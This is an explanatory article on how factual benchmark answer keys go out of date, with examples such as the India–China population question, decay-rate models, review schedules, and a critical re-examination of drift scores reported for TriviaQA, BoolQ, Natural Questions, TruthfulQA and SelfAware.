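# Benchmark answer keys that go out of date as facts and expert guidance change

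## What does it mean for an answer key to go out of date?

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how truthfully a language model answers questions. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of questions, a reference answer to each, and a rule for comparing the model's replies with those answers. Together, the reference answers form the answer key. Some are right when written but wrong a few years later, because presidents lose elections, medical bodies rewrite their advice and statisticians correct their counts. Answer keys are mostly left unchanged. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) observes that early question sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions were built on the assumption that answers are static. Only a few later ones, including FreshQA and RealTime QA, have maintainers who keep the answers current.

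A simple example is the question of which country has the most people. *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country* (Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth, 2023), a United Nations policy brief, predicted that India would pass China in April 2023. A month later, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SelfAware benchmark, whose key gives China. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) opens with this mismatch, in which a model that answers "India" is correct but gets no credit.

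That reference answer is probably older than SelfAware itself. SelfAware combines 1,032 unanswerable questions with 2,337 answerable ones, which Yin and colleagues took from SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, datasets that other groups published between 2016 and 2018. The population question has a definite answer, so it presumably came from one of those datasets. If so, China was correct when someone first recorded it but, by the UN's estimate, was already a month out of date when SelfAware appeared. This doesn't affect SelfAware's main result, which measures how well a model spots the unanswerable questions. The stored answers do matter for a secondary accuracy figure, and for anyone who reuses the set to test factual knowledge, as Jiang and colleagues did.

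### How a benchmark grades an answer

In a copy of the SelfAware key on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, each record holds a question, a list of accepted strings and the name of the older dataset it came from. The list for a question whose answer is New York includes "ny state", "nova york" and the misspelling "new yourk", and the longest list in the file has 358 entries. Such lists suit string matching, the simplest kind of grading, in which a program looks for an accepted string in the model's output. Yin and colleagues graded the ordinary questions similarly, by whether the output contained the correct answer. Taken literally, this rule would reject the reply "India" where the key expects "China", but accept "India, which overtook China in 2023" because it contains the word "China".

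Other graders allow more freedom of wording. Some compute the word overlap between the reply and the reference and set a pass mark. Researchers increasingly use a second language model, called the judge, to compare the two. Jiang and colleagues instructed theirs to check whether two answers state the same fact, allowing for synonyms, abbreviations and different date formats, and human checkers put its accuracy at 97 percent. Following such instructions, a judge will accept "the People's Republic of China" for "China" but reject "India".

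*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) largely answers whether better instructions would let a judge grade correctly when the reference is out of date, although the paper addresses a different fault. It distinguishes two standards. Reference faithfulness requires the reference answer to support everything in the reply. Factual correctness requires that the reply contradict nothing in the reference and contain no false specific claim. A person labeled 900 replies from three small models for factual correctness, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of automated graders.

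The choice of standard made a large difference to the number of false alarms. With a prompt to treat the reference as ground truth and use no outside knowledge, the judge, GPT-5.4, wrongly flagged between 110 and 144 of the 300 replies from each model as hallucinations (made-up or false claims). With a prompt based on factual correctness, it wrongly flagged between 16 and 40. Many of the extra false alarms seem to have come from true details that a short reference leaves out. When Valjakka and colleagues cut such details from the replies, the false-alarm rate fell from 52.9 to 23.2 percent.

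Even with the improved prompt, the judge would still flag "India", because it must flag any reply whose core answer names a different entity, value or fact from the reference. The human annotators also put the reference first and used outside sources only where it left a claim unsettled. Both procedures therefore allow for a reference that is incomplete, but not for one that is no longer true.

Let *m* be the model's answer, *r* the reference answer and *c* the answer that is correct today. An ordinary benchmark score is the share of questions on which *m* = *r*. Readers want to know how often *m* = *c*, but the calculation doesn't include *c*. The two shares are equal as long as *r* = *c*. For the population question, *r* is China and *c* is India, so a model's answer can match either *r* or *c* but not both. Jiang and colleagues had to search the web for *c* before they could compare *m*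 with *c*.

### The world, the guidance and the estimate

Jiang and colleagues count a question as time-sensitive if it has a verifiable factual answer that can change because of events, new leadership, scientific progress or changing data. This definition works for finding such questions, but it groups together changes that have quite different implications for the old answer.

Sometimes an answer key goes out of date because the world changes. A key from 2023 that gives Joe Biden as president of the United States was correct until 20 January 2025, and adding "in 2023" to the question would make it correct again. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a study of models misled by old documents, defines two answers for each item, a timely one that is correct when the test takes place and a superseded one that was correct earlier. For some items, the study also verifies the period in which the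 old evidence holds. The span of dates during which a reference answer is correct is its valid period.

An answer can go out of date because of a single event or on a predictable schedule. Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform made many answers out of date at once. *ViAdminShift* (2026) builds a benchmark around that reform, storing the pre-reform answers and including units that the reform did not change as a control. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives "How old is Barack Obama?" as an example of the time-sensitive questions in established benchmarks. The answer to that question changes every year on his birthday.

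An answer key can go out of date when expert guidance changes. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors on prevention, recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties at raised risk of heart disease. In 2022 it replaced this with a weaker recommendation that leaves the decision to the individual patient and doctor. Whether the 2016 answer was ever true depends on the question. The answer to "What does the Task Force recommend?" is valid for a clear period, like the name of a president. The answer to "Should this patient start taking aspirin?" has no such period, because if the later reading of the evidence is better, aspirin was already a doubtful choice for some of those patients in 2016, even though doctors who prescribed it were following the best advice available. Exam questions tend to be of the second kind, but their answer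 keys are based on what the guidance recommended.

Sometimes the fact stays the same and only the estimate changes. The question "How many people lived in Moldova in mid-2021?" specifies a date, so later events there can't change the answer. Yet the United Nations' *World Population Prospect 2022* (2022) estimated 3.0 million, about 0.96 million (23.9 percent) below the figure in the previous edition, from 2019. The statisticians had new official estimates for 2014 to 2020, based on usual residents, and had revised their fertility and migration figures back to 2000. An answer key with the older figure of roughly 4 million had the best-supported answer at the time, but by the later estimate that answer was always wrong, and adding "in mid-2021" would not correct it.

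India's passing China in population was a change in the world, but the date it happened is an estimate, and that estimate has changed too. Gordon (2022), in Fortune's *China's baby bust is so dramatic, India will surpass it*, reported that in July 2022 the UN moved its forecast to 2023, four years earlier than it had expected. Pew Research Center's *Key facts as India surpasses China as the world's most populous country* (2023) cautioned in February of that year that India might already have passed China, since the UN figures were projections. Hertog and colleagues called the date approximate and subject to revision; India had last held a census in 2011.

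Later figures seem to have changed the best-supported answer even to the dated question "Which country had the most people in 2022?" A table on StatisticsTimes, a site that compiles public data, uses numbers from the UN's 2022 edition and has China ahead by 8.7 million people in 2022. A later table on the same site, *India vs China by population*, has India ahead by 243,643 in the same year. The second answer isn't secure either, because India's lead is small compared with the rise of more than eight million in its 2022 figure from one table to the other.

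A key that was wrong when it was written has a different problem from one that has gone out of date. Jiang and colleagues cite audits of three reasoning benchmarks, SocialIQa, FauxPas-EAI and ToMi, that found duplicated items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers. The SelfAware key has similar errors. For the energy in the light to which human eyes are most sensitive, the only accepted answer is "216 kj/mol" preceded by nineteen stray digits and a spade symbol, apparently left over from web formatting, so strict string matching would mark a correct answer wrong. In another record, the question is what a half-minute commercial cost and the accepted answer is "$5 million", but neither the broadcast nor the year is named.

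Whether old scores are still valid depends on why the answer key is out of date. If the world has changed, scores from the period when the key was correct are still valid, but a key that was wrong from the start invalidates every score that used it. If an estimate has been revised, the earlier scores are partly valid, because they measured agreement with the best figure available at the time.

### Four dates

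To tell whether a reference answer is out of date, one needs to know when it was true, when it was recorded, when the model's training data ends and when the test takes place.

People easily confuse when a fact was true with when it was recorded, because a newer record usually holds a newer fact. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a ledger for AI agents' stored memory that records the period when each fact is valid, separately from the order in which facts arrive. Its tests, however, still use order of arrival as a stand-in for time. That stand-in can fail, as it does with SelfAware, where anyone who assumed the May 2023 key reflected the facts of May 2023 would get the wrong country.

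A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data includes little or no material. A model with a cutoff in 2021 could not have learned from its training that India had passed China. A model with a later cutoff could have learned the current answer but may still give an outdated one, because its training text also contains years of older documents. *ViAdminShift* cites a 2026 study in which four openly downloadable models scored a former office-holder above the successor for 4.1 to 10.3 percent of the changes examined, even though the models could still recover the newer name. Adding one line with the date before the question restored the successor in 61 to 81 percent of those cases.

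The last date is the date of the test. Jiang and colleagues gathered their current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, so their as-of date, the date for which they claim those answers are correct, is July 2025. The population answer has not changed since. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) lists India ahead of China, with the usual warning that new data may change the estimates.

The timeline below shows the four dates for the population question. Models A and B are hypothetical, and the third column is based on the UN's 2023 estimate.

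| Date | Event | Correct answer at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Other groups publish the question sets behind SelfAware; the probable date of recording | China |
| December 2021 | Training cutoff of Model A | China |
| April 2023 | India passes China; the valid period of "China" ends | India |
| May 2023 | Yin and colleagues release SelfAware with "China" in the key | India |
| December 2024 | Training cutoff of Model B | India |
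| July 2025 | Test date | India |

Suppose that in July 2025 each model gives the answer that was correct at its own cutoff. Model A answers "China", which was correct in December 2021 but is wrong on the day of the test, and it gets the point. Model B answers "India", which is now correct, but gets no point, so the model with older knowledge scores higher on this item.

If Model A had answered "China" in December 2022, the answer would have matched both the key and the UN's published figures, and no one would have objected to marking it correct. But the later StatisticsTimes table puts India's population above China's that year, so by that table the answer would already have been wrong.

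## Which answers change, and how quickly?

Most large question sets contain some answers that change slowly, some that change quickly, and many that never change, so the speed at which an answer key goes out of date depends on the mix. For example, "China" was the right answer to "Which country has the largest population?" for decades, while the name of an annual award's latest winner is usually right for a year. Researchers can now estimate fairly well what share of questions have answers that can change, but they are much less sure how long each answer will last.

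### How many questions can change

In an early count, Zhang and Choi (*SituatedQA*, 2021) asked crowdworkers whether the answers to about 9,000 questions from four existing datasets depended on when the question was asked. The workers said yes for around 15 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Within that dataset, the share was 11 percent for answers found in the running text of a Wikipedia article and 42 percent for answers found in a table. The shares for the other datasets ranged from 14 percent in MS MARCO to 30 percent in WebQuestions. The MS MARCO figure is the least certain, because the workers chose "maybe" for another 26 percent of its questions.

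Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a small classifier to separate "evergreen" questions from "mutable" ones and ran it on six popular question sets. It marked 18 percent of the questions in Natural Questions and 6 percent of those in TriviaQA as mutable, with an average of 10 percent across all six sets. The Natural Questions figure agrees with the earlier estimate, which is reassuring because that estimate came from people rather than a program.

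On a separate test of 1,270 questions in seven languages, the classifier had an average F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1 (F1 is a measure of accuracy, and 1 is perfect). Some of its mistakes were understandable, such as treating "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as permanent and a question about the area of Liechtenstein as changeable. It wrongly marked stable questions as changeable twice as often as the reverse, so the 18 percent may be slightly too high. Some questions can't be sorted from their wording alone. For example, a list of an actor's films can grow only while the actor is alive.

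### How long an answer lasts

For the time-dependent questions from Natural Questions, Zhang and Choi collected the current answer, the previous one and the dates when each became true. Many of the previous answers had lasted about a year, and some had lasted much longer.

In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) tried to predict how long facts stay true. They trained a language model on facts whose durations were known, partly from news reports and partly from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. The best version came within three years of the true duration for 65 percent of the time-dependent facts, compared with 11 percent for a baseline that always guessed the average. Three years is a wide margin, though, because most of these facts last between one and ten years.

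Zhang and Choi (2023) compared the 2018 and 2021 answers to 322 time-dependent questions and found that 157 of them, or 49 percent, had changed. The sample is small and has a higher share of table questions than Natural Questions does. Roughly 15 percent of Natural Questions depends on time, so if the same rate held there, about 7 percent of the whole answer key would have gone out of date in those three years.

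Most edits don't reflect a change in the world, which makes edit histories less useful as a source of more data than they seem. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (Shrinivasan and Razniewski, 2022) examined 200 changes to the Wikidata entries of Premier League footballers. Only 9 percent reflected a new event, while 62 percent were late additions and 29 percent were corrections.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports how long different types of Wikipedia content last before being replaced. The median ranges from 46 days for the most volatile type to 3,740 days, about ten years, for the fields in the fact boxes beside articles. Category labels never expired. The order is plausible, but the figures call for caution because the shortest ones probably count a lot of rewording as replacement.

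Even with cleaner data, prediction is only moderately good. Shrinivasan and Razniewski used only dated changes and tried to predict whether a fact would change between 2017 and 2020. Their best models scored an F1 of 0.83 for footballers' teams but 0.64 for the head coaches of football clubs, where guessing would give about 0.5. In one of their checks, people made the football-team predictions by hand from Wikipedia articles and scored about 0.80.

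### RecencyQA

The most detailed labels so far come from RecencyQA, a dataset of 4,031 questions that Piryani, Mert and Jatowt introduced in *How often do Answers Change?*. Each question has a recency label, which gives the expected time until its answer first changes, in one of twelve classes from "within an hour" to "never".

Each question also has a stationarity label, which records whether that expected time stays the same. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is non-stationary, because the answer can change hourly during the Games but not between them. A question about the date of an annual summit is stationary.

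The researchers took 2,664 questions from FreshQA, PATQA and SituatedQA, and had Llama 3.3 70B write about 2,400 more. The same model then assigned each question a recency class 13 times, and the researchers used the most common answer as the label. They chose 13 to guarantee a strict majority, but two classes can still tie with six votes each.

To label questions as stationary or non-stationary, the researchers took a vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared it with Llama's 13 replies. They labeled a question non-stationary if the replies fell into more than one class, regardless of the vote. They dropped a question if the replies all fell into one class but the vote was for non-stationary. That left 2,910 stationary and 1,121 non-stationary questions.

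Llama's replies may differ because the pace of change varies or because Llama's estimates of it are unreliable, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, a model asked how often a small town changes its mayor could easily reply "a few years" one time and "many years" the next, even if the town holds an election every four years.

Six graduate students checked 240 of the questions, with three labeling each one. Their majority choice matched the recency label for 76 percent of questions and was within one class of it for 81 percent. They agreed with the stationarity label for 78 percent.

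These figures are decent, but they probably make the dataset look better than it is. The students saw each question with a short passage describing a situation, and the researchers had kept only passages that led Llama to the intended label. Most disagreements were by more than one class, since accepting answers one class away recovered only 5 of the missing 24 percentage points. Neither Llama nor the students looked up when the answers had actually changed, so the labels are informed expectations rather than measurements.

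Piryani and colleagues also tested whether six openly downloadable models from 2024 and 2025 could predict the recency label from the question alone. The best, Gemma 3 27B with a few worked examples in its prompt, chose the right class 52 percent of the time and came within one class 79 percent of the time. Being one class off often doesn't matter when sorting questions into rough groups. Newer models may well do better.

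Gemma did worse on non-stationary questions, where the pace of change varies. It labeled each question twice, using two passages that required different labels. It was right 47 percent of the time with one passage and 45 percent with the other, but right with both for only 14.8 percent of questions. If the two results were independent, that figure would have been about 21 percent. The gap suggests that Gemma often kept its earlier label when the new passage required a different one.

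### A simple decay model

If an answer has the same chance *h* of changing every year, its chance of lasting one year is 1 − *h*, and its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. In a large group of such answers, (1 − *h*)ⁿ is also the share still right after *n* years. In Zhang and Choi's comparison, 51 percent of the answers were unchanged after three years. The cube root of 0.51 is 0.80, so *h* was about 20 percent a year.

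The answers in a real key change at different rates. In a hypothetical key with 1,000 questions, 500 answers never change, 300 change slowly (*h* = 10 percent) and 200 change fast (*h* = 60 percent). The table shows how many reference answers in each group are still right.

| Years after writing | Never-changing | Slow | Fast | Share of key that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0% |
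| 1 | 500 | 270 | 80 | 15.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 243 | 32 | 22.5% |
| 3 | 500 | 219 | 13 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 500 | 177 | 2 | 32.1% |
| 10 | 500 | 105 | 0 | 39.5% |

The key goes out of date quickly at first because of the fast-changing answers, which account for 120 of the 150 wrong answers after one year. By the fifth year almost all of the fast-changing answers are already wrong, so nearly all the new errors come from the slow group. The share of wrong answers can never pass 50 percent, because half of the questions have permanent answers.

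A maintainer can easily misjudge such a key from a single check. The share of wrong answers is 15 percent after one year and 32 percent after five, but a maintainer who checked only after the first year, and assumed that the same rate would continue, would expect 56 percent by the fifth.

The same problem affects the 20 percent estimate from Zhang and Choi's data. A single annual rate of 20 percent fits their result, but so does a mixture in which two-fifths of the questions have a rate of 60 percent and the rest about 7 percent. After ten years, 11 percent of the answers would still be right under the single rate and 30 percent under the mixture. Telling the two apart would require answers from at least one more date.

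### Where the model goes wrong

The formula applies only if the chance of change is the same every year, which is most obviously untrue of elections and annual awards. For example, a key might cover 100 questions about offices that each have an even chance of changing hands at an election every four years. That is equivalent to a yearly rate of 16 percent, so the formula gives 16 wrong answers after one year and 29 after two. But if someone writes the key just after the winners take office, it will have no wrong answers for almost four years and then about 50 at once. If they write it a month earlier, about half the answers will be wrong within weeks.

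Assuming a constant rate also means ignoring an answer's age, which often matters. In an example from Zhang and Choi (2023), the 2018 key gave 2010 as the year of Iceland's last volcanic eruption. Their system predicted that the answer would last ten years, but it counted from 2018 and so missed the eruption of March 2021. Counting from 2010 would have flagged the answer in 2020, before the eruption.

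The rate at which an answer changes can also rise, fall or drop to zero. The record for the tallest building changes more often as construction improves, and the number of episodes of a television series stops changing when the series ends. Footballers tend to change teams every year early in their careers and every three or four years later on, according to Shrinivasan and Razniewski.

Whether answers change separately or together doesn't affect the average number that are wrong, but it does affect the risk that many in one key will go wrong at once. If the answers to the 300 slow questions in the example change independently, about 30 will change each year, and rarely fewer than 20 or more than 40. If all 300 depend on one event that has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the average is still 30, but in most years none will change, and in a year when the event happens, all 300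 will. Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform was an event of this kind. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), which simulates facts going out of date at a uniform rate, acknowledges that real knowledge is correlated and changes unevenly.

Finally, the formula treats an outdated answer as wrong forever. Shrinivasan and Razniewski noted that in March 2021 the question-answering system QAnswer still named Donald Trump as president of the United States. That answer became correct again in January 2025.

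Pletenev and colleagues list "Who is fifth in line to the throne?" among the outdated questions in TriviaQA, where the reference answer is Princess Beatrice. She was fifth in line to the British throne until Prince George was born in 2013. Prince Andrew then became fifth, followed by Prince Harry in 2015, Prince Louis in 2018 and, after the Queen's death in 2022, Harry again. An answer key that named Harry in 2017 would have become wrong in 2018 and, more than four years later, correct again without anyone editing it.

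The formula (1 − *h*)ⁿ gives the share of answers that have never changed, but the share that is right can be higher because an answer can change and later change back. If a superseded answer has a yearly chance *r* of returning, the share that is right settles at *r*/(*h* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. With *h* at 10 percent and *r* at 2 percent, that is about 17 percent. Zhang and Choi's comparison of two dates can't show how often answers return, because an answer that changed and changed back looks the same as one that never changed.

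### How often to review each kind of question

The formula still gives a useful review interval for questions that change at irregular times. If a maintainer accepts a share *p* of a group's answers going out of date before the next check, the interval in years is log(1 − *p*)/log(1 − *h*). With *p* at 10 percent, the slow questions in the example need checking once a year and the fast ones every six weeks. At Zhang and Choi's average rate of 20 percent, the interval is a little under six months.

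This schedule would keep at least 95 percent of the example key right on average, but most of the checks would go to the fast-changing questions. Checking those 200 questions every six weeks takes about 1,700 checks a year, while the 300 slow-changing ones take 300. FreshQA sorts its questions into never-, slow- and fast-changing, so its maintainers could divide the checking in a similar way.

Checking answers at regular intervals is wasteful when the date of the change is known. The answer to "Who won the most recent Best Picture Oscar?" needs only one check a year, on the day after the ceremony. Answers about elected offices need a check when the winner takes office, plus occasional checks for deaths and resignations. Answers about clinical advice are best checked when a new version of the guideline is published.

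When many answers depend on one fact, it helps to tag those questions in advance. A maintainer who has tagged every question that involves a Vietnamese province can check them all on the day a reform takes effect, whereas a yearly rotation could leave some of them wrong for months. Questions labeled "never" need only occasional checks of a small random sample, mainly to catch labeling mistakes such as the one about the most popular social network.

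Old answers can become correct again, so a maintainer who adds a new answer should keep the old ones with their dates. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) stores facts this way, as a series of holders with start and end dates. Prince Harry would appear twice in such a record, with Prince Louis in between.

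## How much of the popular factual benchmarks is out of date, and what does that do to scores?

Zhang and Choi's comparison covered 322 questions from one dataset. In *When Benchmarks Age*, presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, Jiang and colleagues checked the answer keys of five popular benchmarks against answers from the web in July 2025. They also gave the questions to eight language models to measure how often a model loses a point for a current answer. By their count, 24 to 64 percent of the time-sensitive questions have an out-of-date key, depending on the benchmark. The shares are much smaller among all questions, and two of the five figures conflict with other results in the paper.

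The benchmarks are TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SelfAware, BoolQ and TruthfulQA. BoolQ pairs each yes/no question with a supporting passage, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite a common misconception. The eight models came out between July 2023 and September 2024 and answered from memory, without web search. Four were versions of Meta's Llama, two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the other two were Mistral's Ministral 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

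### How the audit worked

Qwen2.5-14B first classified each question three times by whether its answer could change over time, and the majority label was used. As a check, three researchers labeled 150 questions by hand. The model had flagged every question they considered time-sensitive, and its labels matched theirs on 90 percent of the 150. Those figures imply that about one in six of the questions it flagged had a stable answer, which would lower the drift score slightly.

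Perfect detection on 150 questions may not hold across all 25,705. Qwen flagged 10 percent of Natural Questions and 2 percent of TriviaQA, well below the 18 and 6 percent flagged by Pletenev and colleagues' classifier. This audit therefore either used a stricter definition or missed some questions.

A program then searched Wikipedia for the current answer to each flagged question, and GPT-4o-mini extracted an answer from the results. Wikipedia supplied the answer for only 22 percent of the questions. For the rest, Qwen2.5-14B split each question into smaller ones, searched Google, listed the relevant facts and checked whether they were enough to answer it, with a limit of 15 searches.

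Three people reviewed 105 of the retrieved answers and judged 89.52 percent of them accurate, though agreement among the reviewers was only moderate. Retrieval errors can raise or lower the drift score. A wrong web answer raises it when the benchmark's key is correct, and an outdated web answer lowers it when it matches an outdated key. The instructions made the second kind of error more likely because Qwen was to accept information that was "not the most recent" and reject it for its age only if it was more than a decade out of date.

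### The three measures

Let *w* be the answer from the web search, which stands in for the correct current answer *c*. As before, *m* is the model's answer and *r* the reference answer. Jiang and colleagues calculate three figures over the time-sensitive questions in a benchmark:

- Drift score = share of questions with *r* ≠ *w*
- Misleading rate = share of questions with *m* = *w* and *m* ≠ *r*
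- Temporal alignment gap = share with *m* = *w*, minus share with *m* = *r*

Suppose a benchmark has 100 time-sensitive questions and the key is out of date on 30 of them. On those 30, a model gives the current answer 12 times, the old answer 8 times and some other answer 10 times. The drift score is 30 percent and the misleading rate is 12 percent. The gap is 4 percentage points, because the model loses 12 points for current answers and gains 8 for old ones. The other 70 questions don't affect the gap, because the key is current there and an answer matches both the key and the current facts or neither.

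### The reported drift scores

The table shows the scores for July 2025. The number of out-of-date keys follows from the published percentages.

| Benchmark (release) | Questions | Time-sensitive | Out-of-date keys | Drift score | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 11,313 | 251 | 93 | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 3,270 | 450 | 287 | 63.78% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 7,830 | 798 | 193 | 24.19% | 2.5% |
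| TruthfulQA (2022) | 817 | 160 | 59 | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 2,475 | 276 | 78 | 28.26% | 3.2% |

The last column isn't in the paper. An anonymous reviewer calculated it before publication and complained that the paper had left out the most interesting number. Jiang and colleagues argued in reply that these shares understate the bias, because it can affect only time-sensitive questions, and the misleading rate on those reaches 24 percent.

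The reviewer's argument is stronger. A model can lose a point for a current answer only where the key is out of date, so the misleading rate can't be higher than the drift score. Across a whole benchmark, the lost points must therefore be fewer than the last column suggests. The larger percentages are right for anyone using these questions specifically to test up-to-date knowledge. But most people who quote a TriviaQA score mean the whole set, where the problem affects about one question in 120.

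### Two scores that don't add up

BoolQ's 63.78 percent is suspicious because its questions have only two possible answers, so even a random key would disagree with the web only about half the time. If the figure were accurate, nearly two-thirds of the answers would have flipped since 2019. That is conceivable for questions like "Is there a second season?", where the answer tends to change once and stay changed, but it would be surprising for a whole benchmark.

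The results for individual models rule out the reported drift score, which requires the answer key and the web to differ on 287 of the 450 time-sensitive BoolQ questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the web answer on 350 questions and was marked wrong on 77 of those. On the other 273, its answer matched both the web and the key, so the two can differ on at most 177 questions, or 39 percent.

In the same figures, GPT-4o-mini matched only the web on 77 questions and only the key on 57, so the web and the key differ on at least 134 questions, or 30 percent. If all its replies were a plain yes or no, 30 percent would be the exact drift score. Adding the same two counts for each of the other seven models gives between 26 and 28 percent, so 30 percent is a much better estimate than 64 percent.

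The reported score for Natural Questions is too low. GPT-4o-mini gave the web answer but was marked wrong on 192 of the 798 questions. If only 193 keys were out of date, it must have given the current answer to all but one of those questions while getting only 103 of the other 605 right, which isn't believable. It matched only the key on another 88 questions, so at least 280 keys, or 35 percent, were out of date. Zhang and Choi's figure of 49 percent after three years also suggests the score is too low, although it came from a different mix of questions.

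The judge model made mistakes in about 3 percent of its comparisons, which could explain a few points of these discrepancies but hardly 24 points for BoolQ or 11 for Natural Questions. A copying error is more likely, because both doubtful scores are identical to two decimal places to figures in another of the paper's tables, which shows the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-14B matched the web.

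The next table repeats the calculation for all five benchmarks, using GPT-4o-mini's results.

| Benchmark | Reported drift score | Possible range | Range as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 37% | 32–68% | 0.7–1.5% |
| BoolQ | 64% | 30–39% | 4.1–5.4% |
| Natural Questions | 24% | 35–87% | 3.6–8.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 37% | 31–72% | 6.0–14.1% |
| SelfAware | 28% | 29–82% | 3.3–9.1% |

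The upper limits are very loose for every benchmark except BoolQ, because GPT-4o-mini often matched neither answer and those questions could count either way. The reported scores for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA are near the bottom of their ranges, so I expect the true scores for the others to be near the bottom of theirs too.

Correcting for retrieval errors could lower all of these figures. In the worst case, all of the wrong web answers (10.48 percent) disagreed with a correct answer key. The reported 24.19 percent for Natural Questions would then fall to 13.7 percent of questions, or about 15 percent of those with a correct web answer. The same correction would lower the minimum of 35 percent to about 27 percent.

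The drift score also counts keys that were wrong from the start. In their reply to the reviewers, Jiang and colleagues give an example from BoolQ about the British broadcaster ITV's streaming service, "Do you have to pay to use the ITV hub". The keyed answer is yes, but viewers can now watch free with adverts or pay £5.99 a month. But BoolQ's old passage describes a paid service, ITV Hub+, that let subscribers watch without adverts. This suggests that a free version with adverts already existed, in which case the key was never right.

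Drift scores don't rise steadily with a benchmark's age. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA have almost the same score, although TriviaQA is five years older, and the benchmarks with the highest and lowest reported scores came out two months apart. Release dates are also a poor guide to the age of the questions, since SelfAware reuses older ones. The mix of fast-changing and slow-changing questions probably matters more than the release date.

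The reviewers also objected that every stage of the audit relied on language models with little human checking, that researchers already knew benchmarks age, and that the paper offers no remedy. The first objection looks the most serious, given the two doubtful scores, which no reviewer questioned. One reviewer asked whether maintainers could afford such a process. Retrieving answers to the 798 time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions cost $49.53, or about six cents each, and at that rate all five benchmarks would cost around $120. Paying people to verify the answers would cost far more.

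### Points lost and points gained

Across the eight models and five benchmarks, the misleading rate ranges from 7.6 to 24.1 percent. GPT-4o-mini has the highest rate on four benchmarks and Qwen2.5-14B on the fifth. A high rate is a good sign for a model, since it means the model often gave the current answer.

GPT-4o-mini lost credit on 37 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions for giving current answers and gained credit on 12 for giving outdated ones, so a corrected key would raise its score by 25 questions, or 3.1 percentage points. Llama 3 8B lost credit on 13 and gained it on 25, so its score would fall by 1.5 percentage points. The old key therefore shifts the gap between the two models' scores by 4.5 percentage points in Llama's favor.

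Jiang and colleagues suggest two ways to adjust a benchmark score for drift: adding the temporal alignment gap or adding the misleading rate, each scaled down to the whole benchmark. The second overcorrects whenever a model has given any old answers, because it restores the lost points but doesn't remove the undeserved ones. For GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, the first method would add 3.1 points and the second 4.5.

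The gap is positive in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, so the researchers conclude that today's models mostly agree more with current facts than with the old keys. But the four Llama models have a positive gap in only 8 of their 20 combinations, while the other four models have one on all five benchmarks. Release dates don't explain this, since Llama 3.2 came out in the same month as Qwen2.5. The researchers attribute it to differences in architecture and training data between the model families.

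The audit's design may also explain part of the gaps. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B extracted the web answers, and where the sources were unclear, each may have extracted the answer it would have given without them. On four of the five benchmarks, these two models' own answers also match the web answers most often. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Ministral was not used in the retrieval and its gaps are positive too.

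### BoolQ's old passages

The BoolQ results so far come from giving models only the questions, without the passages. When the researchers added the passages, as the benchmark's creators intended, seven of the eight models moved toward the old answers. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from +4.4 to −14.9 points and Ministral's from +4.9 to −15.8. Llama 2, which already leaned toward the old answers, barely changed.

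If 134 of the 450 keys are out of date, then without the passage GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77 of those questions and the old answer to 57. With the passage, it would have given about 33 current answers and 100 old ones.

BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that answers from the passage is doing the task correctly, although Jiang and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the models. The key is also still right about what the passage says. The result is a problem for people who report BoolQ with passages as a measure of factual knowledge. Correcting the key wouldn't be enough to fix such a test, because the passages would still contain the old facts.

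### How an old key can reverse a ranking

An out-of-date answer key can rank two models in the wrong order when one has more recent knowledge than the other. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have out-of-date keys, and model A knows slightly more than model B overall and has more recent knowledge. Model A could still score lower than model B, because the old keys would mark its up-to-date answers wrong.

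| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 940 questions with sound keys | 752 | 743 |
| Current answers on the other 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Old answers on the other 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Score with the old key | 762 | 783 |
| Score with the corrected key | 792 | 753 |

B leads by 21 with the old key, but A leads by 39 with the corrected one. The lead shifts by 60 because A gave 30 more current answers than old ones, while B gave 30 fewer. If each model had given as many current answers as old ones, the order would not have changed.

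With *k* out-of-date keys, the largest possible shift is 2*k*, which would happen if A gave only current answers and B only old ones. If 6 percent of a benchmark's keys are out of date, correcting them therefore cannot reverse a lead of more than 12 percentage points. On 1,000 questions at this level of accuracy, sampling error typically produces a difference of up to about 19 correct answers between two equally good models, so the shift in the example is around three times as large.

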